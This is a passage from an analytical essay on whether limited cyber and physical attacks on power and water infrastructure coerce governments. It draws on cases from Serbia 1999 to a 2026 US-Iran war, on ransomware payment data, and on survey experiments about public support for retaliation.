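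During the June 2025 war, Predatory Sparrow took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from an Iranian exchange and sent it to addresses where nobody could retrieve it. Giving up the money was a sunk cost in Fearon's sense and good evidence that the group wasn't after profit, since a criminal would have kept it. But Israel was already bombing Iran, so Iranian leaders hardly needed more evidence of Israel's resolve.

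### A dam in Norway and the grid in Russia

On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. Radio Canada International's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* reported that the valve released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone closed it. According to Water Power Magazine, the dam mainly serves fish farming, and the flow was well below flood capacity. A three-minute video of the control panel, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on Telegram.

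In August Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's security service, publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers. According to iNFOnews' *Norwegian police say pro-Russian hackers were likely behind suspected sabotage*, she said states typically use other groups to break into facilities and show "look what we can do if we want to", and the groups brag about it afterwards. She said such operations aim to influence people and cause fear.

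The video is good evidence that the hackers wanted an audience, but it doesn't show that anybody in Moscow gave an order, and Russia's embassy called the accusation unfounded. The hackers made no known demand. Another group, Server Killers, did give a reason when it claimed three days of attacks on Norway's online public services in August 2026. According to News in English's *Russian hackers declare cyber war on Norway over its support for Ukraine* (2026), the group was angry that Norway had recently renewed its support for Ukraine. The renewal suggests that the attack on the dam had not discouraged the government. The attack was never likely to, because it released only a little extra water from a fish-farming reservoir.

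American officials appear to have sent Russia a warning through the press. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling software inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Volt Typhoon later had similar access to American utilities, but in the Russian case the intruder's own officials let the news out. National Security Council officials told the newspaper that they had no security concerns about its publishing the details. A few days earlier John Bolton, the national security adviser, had warned Russia and others that they would face consequences for cyber operations against the United States.

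President Trump then called the report "a virtual act of treason" and said it was untrue. The newspaper had written that officials were reluctant to brief him in detail because he might cancel the operation or discuss it with foreigners. Russia's leaders therefore had more reason to believe that the United States could cause a blackout, which raised *k* in the earlier model, but they also had more reason to doubt that its president would order one, which may have lowered *r*.

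Russia is not known to have cut off power in the United States since then, but it had not done so before either. It continued to spy, and in 2020 its foreign intelligence service used the software company SolarWinds to get into several American government departments.

### Two ransoms

Criminals who want money have to name a price and give the victim a way to pay it. In a ransomware attack, they encrypt the victim's files and offer to sell the key that unlocks them. They often also threaten to publish stolen copies.

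On 7 May 2021 a group called DarkSide encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, chose to negotiate that evening and paid $4.4 million the next day. A month later he told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that he had wanted every available means of restarting the pipeline quickly, and that the decryption key had helped but was not perfect (*Senate Hearing 117-429*).

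Colonial turned out not to need the decryption tool it had paid for, because it was able to restore its systems from backups, Government Technology reported. But when Blount paid, he expected that checking the backups would take several days and that the pipeline could be shut for a week if they were corrupted, so the payment was in effect a precaution. The pipeline restarted on 12 May. DarkSide announced soon afterwards that it was closing, and the FBI recovered roughly $2.3 million of the payment, as CBS News reported.

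Costa Rica refused to pay a group called Conti, which attacked its finance ministry and other public bodies in April 2022. According to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack*, the outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, rejected a reported demand for $10 million and said the attackers wanted to threaten the country's stability during a change of government. Conti later demanded $20 million. The Tico Times' *Conti Group threatens Costa Rican government once again* (2022) quotes a message in which the group said it was "determined to overthrow the government by means of cyberattack". Conti also published most of the data it claimed to have stolen.

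CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* counts 27 institutions attacked by Conti or a second group, Hive. Tax and customs systems stopped, teachers went unpaid, and health officials could not open medical records. The disruption lasted until the end of June. Hive attacked the social security fund on 31 May and demanded $5 million, which the government also refused to pay. Microsoft and the American, Israeli and Spanish governments helped restore services. The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense* reported that, a year later, the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, said the country had recovered with stronger defences than ever.

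A Costa Rican trade association estimated losses of $125 million in the first 48 hours, six times the larger ransom, but paying could not have recovered that money. Paying would also have embarrassed Chaves much more than it did Colonial's Blount, who paid quietly and told the public later. Chaves would have been giving in to people who had announced that they wanted to overthrow him. Conti may not have expected the money. AdvIntel, a security company following the group, argued that Conti was already breaking up and wanted publicity.

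### How many victims pay

The latest figures suggest that about one victim in five pays. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), from a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reported that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The payment rate had risen slightly from 19% in the second quarter. That was the lowest Coveware had recorded, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), which Coveware's parent company publishes. Veeam's issue for the last quarter of 2025 gives the annual averages:

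| Year | Share of Coveware's cases in which the victim paid |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% |
| 2020 | 70% |
| 2021 | 49% |
| 2022 | 41% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 30% |
| 2025 | 24% |

A second response company, GuidePoint, had a similar result in the third quarter of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reported that just under 21% of its clients paid (about six of 29), down from 50% a year earlier.

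Surveys give a higher payment rate. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), based on 2,158 respondents in 17 countries, found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average of the previous four years. Coveware also counts cases in which criminals only stole data, and its clients are not a representative sample, so both figures can be right. The steep fall in Coveware's rate may partly reflect a change in the kind of attack its clients face.

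Sophos also found that 72% of local and state government bodies paid, more than in any other sector. So public authorities do give in to hackers, at least when the hackers want money and services have stopped. Paying to recover files is not a foreign policy concession, however, and a town council can usually do it without changing anything else it does.

### A key and a promise

A decryption key gives the victim some assurance, because the victim can test it. Criminals often unlock a sample file before payment to prove they can. Once the victim has a working key, the criminals cannot lock those files again without another attack. Even with a key, recovery takes eight days on average, according to Veeam.

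A victim who pays to keep stolen data private receives only a promise. When police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found that it had not deliberately deleted any victim's data since 2022, although many victims had paid for deletion. A thief may also be unable to keep the promise. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack on the software company Klue, in which somebody reportedly paid the hackers to delete customers' data but a separate criminal group had kept samples. A few months later, leaked chat logs from another gang, Silent Ransom Group, exposed several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

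Victims seem to have learned from such cases. The gang CL0P has repeatedly stolen data from many users of the same software at once, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in its first such campaign, in 2021. For the later campaigns, Veeam's figures are close to 20% in early 2023, around 2.5% a few months afterwards and zero in 2024. Some of that fall may be because the second campaign of 2023 hit more than 2,000 organisations, many of which may have lost nothing very sensitive. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients who had suffered only theft paid, compared with 19% of all its clients, a small gap in the expected direction.

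A state that threatens another blackout is in much the same position as the data thief. It can promise not to attack again, but the target cannot inspect foreign hackers' computers to check that they have given up their access. The state could reveal how it got in, but the target would not know whether that was the only way, and the state would be giving up its threat before it could be sure of the concession.

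In 2010 the computer scientist Neil Rowe proposed that states design cyberattacks they could reverse, for example by encrypting an enemy's data and handing over the key afterwards. The attacker could then offer to undo the damage in return for a concession, though it still couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't attack again. The idea also works badly for short outages, because the hackers have nothing left to offer once the victim has restored service, as the crew in Braham did by restarting their pump.

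### Counting concessions between rival states

*Cyber Strategy*, a 2018 book by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, is the best-known attempt to measure how often cyber operations coerce governments. It covers 192 cyber episodes between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Its main finding, quoted in a review also titled *Cyber Strategy* (Newsome, 2018), is that 5.7% of these, or 11 cases, led to an observable concession. A concession counted only if the target changed its behaviour in a way that gave the attacker a strategic advantage.

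In *Cyber Strategy*, a conference talk on the research, Valeriano (2018) reports that disruption, espionage and sabotage all usually failed to compel a rival. When a state did succeed, it had generally also used diplomatic pressure, sanctions or military threats, so the 11 successes are doubtful evidence of what hacking can do by itself.

One of Newsome's two main objections is that the authors should not have coded the Sony attack as a failure. They accepted that the target's behaviour had changed, but said the outcome was not what North Korea intended. Newsome points out that the distributors and then Sony gave in, and that other producers became warier of films that might upset governments. But recoding the attack as a success would raise the rate only from 5.7% to 6.3%.

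His more important objection is that most cyber operations are not attempts to compel anybody, so counting all of them makes coercion look less successful than it is. A spy who secretly steals a document, for example, is not seeking a concession. In a later version of the dataset, covering 2000 to 2016, 54% of the operations were espionage. If the mix was similar in the earlier version, and none of the 11 concessions followed an act of espionage, about one in eight of the remaining operations was followed by a concession. That rate is still low, but the remaining operations may include many attacks that were not meant to win a concession.

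Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019), who studied Russia, China, Iran and North Korea for the RAND Corporation, found that states often try to coerce their neighbours while denying responsibility and without making clear demands. Researchers therefore have to guess which operations were meant to coerce, and can't easily exclude the others from the count. The data also omit any demand or concession that both governments kept secret.

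A Cato Institute paper that uses the same data, up to 2016, finds that cyberattacks neither provoked further cyberattacks nor deterred them. This is mildly encouraging for an attacker, but a target can retaliate in other ways, as the United States did with sanctions over the Sony attack.

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 military operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. They judged the cyberattacks only by what happened on the battlefield, so they did not have to guess intentions. If cyberattacks had worked as coercion or helped the troops, fighting should have changed after them in some regular way. It did not, and hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events on the ground. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result.

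Kostyuk and Zhukov's study is good evidence that routine wartime hacking had little effect on the fighting. But much of that hacking consisted of minor attacks, such as flooding websites with traffic, and a method that looks for regular patterns across hundreds of events could easily miss the effect of one blackout. The study also measured violence, such as artillery fire, rather than policy, so it might not detect that a blackout had made a minister more willing to negotiate.

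### A deadline for three reactors

In December 2014, just after the Sony attack, a self-styled anti-nuclear group gave South Korea the kind of ultimatum that Schelling thought compellence needed. According to The Cipher Brief, the group demanded that the country shut down three nuclear reactors by Christmas Day, or it would release 100,000 pages of sensitive documents and cause "secondary destruction". Over the preceding days it had published reactor blueprints and employee information. It also asked, rather vaguely, for $10 billion. The reactors kept running, and Christmas passed without any damage to them. South Korean investigators later blamed North Korea.

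The operator knew what the group wanted and by when, so it could have complied, but it had little reason to. The blueprints proved that the hackers had stolen documents, not that they could damage a reactor, and closing three reactors would have been very expensive. Once the deadline passed, it was also obvious that the group had not carried out its threat of destruction. Hackers who simply tell a government to back down, without setting a deadline, avoid that embarrassment, which may be one reason states leave their demands vague.

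Criminals' demands are easier to negotiate because a gang can lower the ransom if the victim hesitates. A government that wants another to abandon an ally has less room to bargain. It might settle for a delayed arms shipment or a softer statement, but it has to communicate that offer, and if it denies responsibility for the attack, it needs an intermediary to do so.

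## Limited strikes with bombs, missiles and drones

Bombs usually wreck what they hit, so they rarely cause short outages like those in Ukraine or Minnesota. The nearest exception is NATO's attack on Serbia's power grid in May 1999, which cut off electricity for hours and did little lasting damage.

### Serbia, May 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority, and let an international force in. It largely spared the electricity supply for almost six weeks. On the night of 2 May, American stealth aircraft dropped bombs that scattered fine conductive threads over five transformer yards. The threads short-circuited the equipment, and about 70% of the country lost power. The Serbian paper *NATO attack on FR Yugoslavia in 1999* says that all of Serbia was without electricity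 for hours.

According to Slate's *A Bomb That Drops Spools of Wire?*, the United States used such bombs when it wanted to limit long-term damage to civilian infrastructure, because a plant can run again once workers have cleared the threads away. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2000) reports that this took about 15 hours after the first attack. NATO repeated the attack several times. The outages were short, but *How NATO blacks out Belgrade* (Varadarajan, 1999) reported that they forced hospitals to run on generators, disrupted the water supply and stopped public transport.

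On 3 May NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, told reporters that the alliance now had "its finger on the light switch" and could turn the power off whenever it wanted. Later that month he said that if Milošević wanted his people to have water and electricity, he only had to accept NATO's five conditions, and the bombing would stop. Shea thus supplied most of what the attacks on Ukraine and Minnesota had lacked by making clear to the Serbs who had cut off their power, what NATO wanted and how to stop the bombing.

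NATO also kept its capability after demonstrating it. Serbian engineers could clear the threads but could not stop aircraft from returning, whereas the owner of a hacked utility can often close the route the hackers used. So *k*, the earlier model's term for the chance that the attacker can still do great harm, stayed high.

Even so, Milošević held out for another month, and NATO moved on to more destructive attacks. On 28 May Democracy Now! reported that NATO had hit two major relay stations in its heaviest night of raids so far, leaving most of Belgrade and large parts of Serbia without electricity. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on 3 June.

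In *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a study of that decision for the American research institute RAND, Stephen Hosmer (2001) found that the intensifying bombing of infrastructure made the Serbian public and officials in Belgrade more interested in ending the war. In Hosmer's view, Milošević felt he had to settle because he expected massively destructive bombing if he refused, and thought he might lose power as a result.

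This explanation fits Schelling's view of coercion, since it rests on harm that NATO could still withhold. But it implies that the thread bombs contributed little. By June NATO had been bombing for ten weeks, and Milošević hardly needed a temporary blackout to believe that it could do more. The blackouts may have shown him that NATO was now willing to attack the electricity supply, but the heavier raids of late May were stronger evidence of that.

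Other pressures on Milošević grew at the same time. Russia had supported him diplomatically, but its envoy joined Finland's president in presenting the terms. NATO governments were discussing a ground invasion. The terms were also easier to accept than those Milošević had rejected before the war, because they put Kosovo under the United Nations and dropped a demand for NATO troops to have free movement throughout Yugoslavia. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* (2000) that nobody can sensibly separate the effect of air power from pressures like these, because each made the others more effective.

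*Winning Ugly*, Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon's Brookings history of the Kosovo war, describes the smaller American strikes of the preceding years as generally unsuccessful and meant more to punish and "send a message" than to compel anybody to change course. The strikes did little for American credibility. Milošević had seen the United States strike and stop before, so he may have expected it to stop again.

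### Abqaiq, September 2019

An attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry comes closer to a single limited strike. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the processing plant at Abqaiq and the oilfield at Khurais, cutting output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of Saudi production and 5% of the world's supply. Nobody reported any deaths, and the state oil company, Aramco, restored production within weeks.

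The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that Saudi Arabia was fighting in Yemen, claimed the attack. American and Saudi officials blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. United Nations investigators later judged it unlikely that the Houthis were responsible. A physical strike can therefore be nearly as deniable as a hack, although in this case investigators had wreckage to examine.

President Trump said the United States was "locked and loaded", but he ordered no airstrikes. He imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent about 3,000 troops to Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported that the United States had also carried out a secret cyber operation against Iran. Saudi Arabia did not retaliate openly.

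Saudi policy then changed in ways that Iran could welcome. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that the kingdom had asked the leaders of Iraq and Pakistan to speak to Iran about reducing tensions. The Saudis also began indirect talks with the Houthis. Saudi and Iranian officials met in Baghdad in April 2021, and in March 2023 the two countries restored diplomatic relations in an agreement that China brokered.

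This is probably the best evidence that a limited strike on infrastructure can coerce, because the first overtures came so soon. The Saudis may have reconsidered because the attack showed that their air defences could not protect the centre of their economy, and the American response showed that the United States might not fight for them. The restoration of relations is much weaker evidence, since it came three and a half years later. By then the war in Yemen had reached a stalemate, the United States had a new president, and the Saudi crown prince wanted a calm region for his economic plans.

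If Iran's main aim was relief from American sanctions, the attack failed, because the sanctions tightened. The reconciliation did not last either. In 2026 Iran struck a Saudi refinery, and the Saudi air force secretly bombed Iranian launch sites.

Aramco had also suffered a large cyberattack in August 2012, when hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 of its office computers. No comparable Saudi overture to Iran followed. The attacker and victim were apparently the same in both cases, but the missiles halved the country's oil production and the hackers didn't reduce it at all. The difference in Saudi behaviour may therefore have had more to do with the damage than with the weapon.

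### Russia's bombardment of Ukraine's grid

Russia's missile and drone campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply, which began on 10 October 2022, goes well beyond a limited strike, but it shows how much damage a government can absorb without giving in. The International Energy Agency estimated in September 2024 that Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage and occupation, including Europe's largest nuclear plant, which Russia captured. By comparison, the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 kept a fraction of one per cent of a day's electricity from customers.

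The first barrages hardly affected Ukrainians' willingness to fight. In a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) survey conducted less than two weeks after the campaign began, 86% of Ukrainians wanted to continue armed resistance even if Russia went on shelling their cities, while 10% preferred to negotiate. The share who opposed giving up any territory for peace went from 87% in September 2022, before the campaign, to 85% in December, after two months of power cuts.

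Willingness to compromise grew later. In December 2024, 51% opposed giving up territory and 38% were willing to accept it. In January 2026, during another winter of severe outages, KIIS asked about handing all of the Donbas to Russia in return for security guarantees. A little over half rejected this outright, and about two in five said they would accept it, most of them reluctantly.

The loss of heat and light may have contributed to this change, but so may the failed counteroffensive of 2023, the army's losses and doubts about American support. The first winter is a better test of the attacks' effect because fewer other things were going badly for Ukraine, and opinion barely changed then. Despite the later change in public opinion, the government has not given Russia the territory it demands.

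In March 2025, after Ukrainian drones had repeatedly hit Russian oil refineries, Russia and Ukraine accepted an American proposal to stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days, although each soon accused the other of breaking the truce. A government that won't give up land to protect its power stations may still agree to stop attacking the other side's in return for the same restraint.

### Threats and strikes in the 2026 war with Iran

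In the American and Israeli war with Iran, which was also far from limited, both sides threatened or hit particular power and water plants to influence each other. In a few cases the order of events is clear enough to examine.

Iran responded to the opening attacks partly by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas passes. On 21 March, Trump threatened to attack Iran's power plants unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours (Dlouhy, 2026, *Trump gives Iran 48 hours on Hormuz, threatens power plants*). This was a clear example of a compellent threat, with a named coercer, a specific demand and a deadline.

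In return, Iran's Defense Council promised a "decisive and devastating response" to attacks on Iranian energy infrastructure, according to Michigan Public's *Iran threatens strikes on Gulf power plants* (2026). The speaker of parliament said that energy and desalination plants across the region would be legitimate targets. Several Gulf states depend on desalination for most of their drinking water, so Iran could threaten their water supply as well as their electricity.

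Hours before the deadline, Trump announced a five-day delay. He said the two countries had held productive talks, which Iran denied. Iranian state television said he had backed down "following Iran's firm warning" (AP, *U.S. won't strike Iran's power plants for 5 days*, 2026). On 26 March he delayed the strikes again, until 6 April, and said Iran had asked him to (RFE/RL, 2026).

Iran's threats may have deterred Trump. He may also have wanted to calm the oil market, since prices plunged after he announced the first delay, or believed that the talks were going well. In any case, a leader who sets a public deadline and postpones it twice gives the target a reason to doubt the next one. In Fearon's account, public threats tie leaders' hands because backing down would hurt them, but Trump seems to have found it fairly easy to back down.

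The next deadline brought a two-week ceasefire. Trump accepted it on 7 April, less than two hours before he was due to order attacks on civilian infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Trump Agrees Ceasefire as Iran Signals Hormuz Safe Passage* (2026). He had warned earlier that day that "a whole civilisation will die tonight". Iran agreed to reopen the strait temporarily and called the truce a victory, according to AFP's *U.S., Iran agree to two-week truce after Trump threats* (2026).

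Iran formally met the threat's demand just before the deadline. But it also got a pause in a bombing campaign that had lasted more than five weeks, and it closed the strait again almost at once after Israel bombed Lebanon. The threat would have looked like a success on 8 April but not a week later.

A similar sequence followed in June, when an American strike damaged water reservoirs at Sirik. Iran said 20,000 people had lost their drinking water. Trump then said he would attack Iran "very hard" if it did not agree to a deal. President Masoud Pezeshkian replied that threats to infrastructure showed "desperation, not strength", according to *Pezeshkian* (2026), a 10 June report by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV. Four days later the two governments announced an agreement under which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports.

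The damage at Sirik may have sped up the negotiations, but they had been going on for months and both sides made concessions. Pezeshkian's defiance shows that a leader can reject a threat in public in the same week that his diplomats settle, so public statements are not reliable evidence of whether a threat worked.

The agreement collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked three commercial ships, and the United States resumed heavy bombing. Spetalnick (2026), in *Trump threatens new Iran escalation and risks repeating old mistakes*, saw little sign that a strategy that had already failed to win concessions would succeed this time. On 17 July Iran acknowledged attacks on its power infrastructure for the first time since the campaign began. AP's *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026) reports that the energy ministry asked people in the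 southern provinces to use less electricity during extreme heat there. By then the American strikes had killed at least 38 people.

The same day, American forces hit a desalination plant at Jask that served 20 to 30 villages, according to NTB's *Drikkevannsforsyning har blitt våpen i Iran-krigen* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report. Iran answered by attacking desalination plants in Kuwait. Kuwait's electricity and water ministry said that Iran had hit its plants on four consecutive days and started several fires (Naharnet, *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday*, 2026). Desalination provides about 90% of Kuwait's drinking water.

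Hackers stopped the pump in Braham a week after the last of those four days. If Iran was responsible, it attacked water supplies in two countries by two different means within a fortnight, in response to much the same American campaign. The missile and drone attacks were more clearly attributed to Iran, since Kuwait immediately blamed it for them, whereas Trump blamed officials in Minnesota for the Braham incident. Neither set of attacks produced a visible American or Kuwaiti concession.

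The fighting slowed in August, though not necessarily because of either weapon. A shortage of interceptor missiles had reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a major attack, and Oman and Qatar were mediating. The two sides were exchanging strikes again in early September.

Infrastructure attacks looked more useful to Iran as part of a longer effort. *How Iran is widening its pressure campaign to force US concessions* (Nakhoul, 2026) cites Gulf officials and analysts who thought Iran was betting it could outlast Washington by steadily raising the cost of the war through attacks on shipping and energy. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) went further, claiming in mid-July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". That now looks too strong, because months later Iran had still not managed to get the American blockade lifted.

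The United States had not got what it wanted either. In mid-November commercial traffic through the strait was about 65% below its pre-war level, and Iran was still demanding American concessions in return for reopening it. Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, judged air power "both essential and insufficient". In August, Press TV's *Energy minister* (2026) reported the Iranian energy minister's claim that even a full-scale American attack could not bring down the country's dispersed power grid. He had every reason to say so even if it was false, but if Iran's leaders believed him, they would have taken the threat less seriously.

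Iran bargained in the spring while its power plants were under threat, and retaliated in July after the United States began hitting them. This fits Schelling's theory, but a few episodes in one war can't establish it. The July strikes also came after an agreement had failed, which gave both sides less reason to trust a new one. The Washington Institute's *Changing Iran’s Coercive Calculus Requires More Than Massing U.S. Forces* (2026) predicted that Tehran would keep using ceasefires to rebuild its forces until Washington imposed strict, verifiable limits. On that view, even Iran's apparent concessions in the spring were partly a way to prepare for more fighting.

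### What the larger counts found

Individual cases can be interpreted in almost any way, so several scholars have tried counting cases. None has counted limited strikes on power and water systems specifically, and the existing counts measure quite different things.

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape studied 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991 and found that hurting civilians hardly ever works, a finding Wilde applied to Russia's cyberattacks. Pape concluded that when bombing did succeed, it was through denial, by persuading a government that its army would fail.

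*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), by Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter, is a statistical study of attempts at coercion by bombing from 1917 to 1999. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was more vulnerable to attack. How vulnerable its civilians were made no difference, and neither did whether it was a democracy.

These findings suggest that cutting off electricity will rarely coerce a government, since it mostly punishes civilians. In his study of Serbia, however, Hosmer thought that pressure from infrastructure bombing helped to end the war, even though the Yugoslav army in Kosovo was still largely intact. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Pape's rule allows for rare exceptions, and Milošević was being asked to give up one province and risked losing power if he refused. Serbia still suggests that a ruler who fears for his position may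 respond to pressure that a more secure government would resist.

Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) counts threats rather than bombing campaigns. Its dataset contains 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. About two-fifths of the threats succeeded. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used a stricter definition of success that excluded cases where the challenger got its way only after substantial fighting. By that standard, threats from states without nuclear weapons succeeded 32% of the time and threats from nuclear states 20%.

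Nuclear states may have done worse because strength in general can be a handicap, as Sechser argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). A target that gives in to a powerful challenger has to worry that the challenger will soon make another demand, so it may prefer to resist now. A strong state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but it doesn't know how much would be enough. This is the problem of assurance again, and it would apply to a highly capable hacker as much as to a large army.

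| Count | What it counts as a case | How often the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser, 1918–2001 | An explicit demand with a threat of military force | About two-fifths of 210 |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, same threats | The same, but success excludes substantial fighting | 32% for non-nuclear states, 20% for nuclear states |
| Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2000–2014 | A cyber episode between rival states, with or without a demand | 5.7% of 192 |

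### Why nobody can subtract one rate from another

The 40% success rate for military threats and the 5.7% rate for cyberattacks have different denominators, so military threats do not necessarily work about seven times as often. Sechser left out every use of force that came without a demand, whereas the cyber count includes espionage.

If, hypothetically, only 27 of the 192 cyber episodes carried a real demand, and all 11 concessions came from those 27, the success rate would be 41%, about the same as Sechser's. Nobody knows the true number. A researcher who counted every border shelling and spy flight as an attempt at coercion would get a much lower success rate for military force.

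The demands also differ. A government may readily release a captured ship's crew but refuse to surrender a province, whatever the threat. The cyber rate would overstate how well hacking works if states mostly used it to pursue small aims, and understate it if they mostly used it to pursue hopeless ones. A fair comparison would use demands that would make the target lose about as much by conceding, the quantity *C* in the earlier model.

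States don't choose their weapons at random. A government that cares enough about a dispute to fight may issue an ultimatum and move its army, while one that cares less may settle for a hack. The target can often tell how much the government cares. Hacks would then be followed by fewer concessions than missile strikes, even if the two were equally persuasive in the same dispute.

Selection also affects the sample of military threats. A target that would certainly give in may do so before anyone openly threatens it, and a challenger that expects defiance may not make a threat. The threats in Sechser's dataset therefore come disproportionately from disputes whose outcome was uncertain. A government can't use the success rate he found to predict how well a threat would work in a dispute picked at random.

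Larger forces backed most of the military threats. When NATO scattered conductive threads over Serbian transformers, it had hundreds of aircraft ready to return with explosives. A target hit by a single missile also learns something about the rest of the attacker's arsenal, and it has to consider an invasion or a longer bombing campaign as well as another missile. It therefore makes little sense to credit the first strike with everything those forces achieved.

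The same problem affects the cyber successes. If we leave out those that sanctions, diplomacy or military threats might explain, the success rate could fall close to zero. Even then, we would not know how much a brief outage would add to a threat that a government already took seriously.

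## How people respond to cyber and physical attacks in surveys and war games

Governments choose weapons to suit the dispute, so the historical record can't show how a target would have reacted to the same damage from a different weapon. In a survey experiment, researchers can describe the same damage to everyone and randomly vary how the attacker caused it. Political scientists have run several such surveys, and others have observed officials and experts in war games. Nearly all of these studies measured how much people wanted to retaliate, but very few measured whether they would give in, which a coercer would also want to know.

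### Equal damage from different weapons

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the US Naval War College, had almost 1,100 Americans read about an attack on a US power plant and say how they wanted their government to respond. They recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes nine versions of the scenario, which varied the means of attack (a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) and the result (economic loss, deaths or radioactive fallout).

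Kreps and Schneider reported on the political science site Good Authority that when an attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents who read about a cyberattack supported airstrikes in return, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. If the nine groups of respondents were about the same size, each had around 120 people, and chance alone could shift the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks by 12 points either way. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because Americans were also less willing to retaliate for cyberattacks across the scenarios overall.

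Kreps and Schneider offered several explanations. Americans had never seen a cyberattack kill thousands of people and may have been unable to imagine one. Hackers are harder to identify than a country that launches an airstrike, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days after the attack. They also suggested that cyberattacks, without bombs or bullets, "may simply not seem as terrifying". If so, cyberattacks may be less useful for coercion, because a public too calm to want airstrikes may also see little reason to make concessions.

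In October 2018, Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel realistic television news reports about a terrorist attack on a railway (*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, 2021). In the lethal version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal version, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Four groups each saw one version, attributed to either a cyberattack or a conventional attack, and a fifth group saw no report. The 1,848 participants in the main experiment rated their support for missile and cyber strikes against the attacker on a scale from 1 to 6.

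When people died, support for retaliation did not depend on whether the attack was cyber or conventional. People who saw a nonlethal cyberattack scored about 0.4 points lower on support than those who saw the lethal conventional attack. Israelis and Britons accounted for most of this difference, and Americans showed none. The effect is modest, given that moving one step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

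The American results are hard to reconcile with Kreps and Schneider's finding that Americans were more forgiving of a cyberattack even when it killed thousands. People may think differently about terrorists on a railway than about an attack on a power plant. The non-lethal version is also a poor substitute for a blackout, since stealing from credit cards doesn't stop any service.

Shandler and colleagues describe their result as a threshold, where a cyberattack provokes as much demand for retaliation as a bombing once it kills somebody. Leal and Musgrave's *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023) suggests a more gradual pattern. They varied several features of an attack at once and found that Americans generally favoured retaliation in kind, but supported harsher responses as economic damage and deaths increased. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) quotes their conclusion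 that there was no bright line between severe and less severe attacks. Either way, a brief outage that hurt nobody would probably provoke only weak public demand for military action.

### Certainty about the attacker

Secrecy may partly explain why people in these surveys respond differently to cyberattacks and physical attacks. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the weapon, the scale of the damage, how certain investigators were about the attacker's identity and how long they took to establish it. Secrecy, meaning slow or uncertain attribution, had the largest effect on public support for retaliation, reducing it after both physical attacks and cyberattacks.

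This fits what Fearon's theory implied about open and deniable attacks. An anonymous drone strike might provoke little more demand for revenge than an anonymous hack. An attack like those on American waterworks in July 2026 might provoke much more if the attacker's government claimed responsibility.

However, Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation regardless of the scale of the attack, which conflicts with the two studies that found deaths made a difference. Their emphasis on secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the railway experiment. In that experiment, the news reports of cyberattacks said that nobody had yet identified the perpetrator, but viewers who saw a lethal cyberattack were as keen to retaliate as those who saw a lethal conventional attack. Uncertainty about the attacker may matter less to people who have just watched a report about a fatal derailment.

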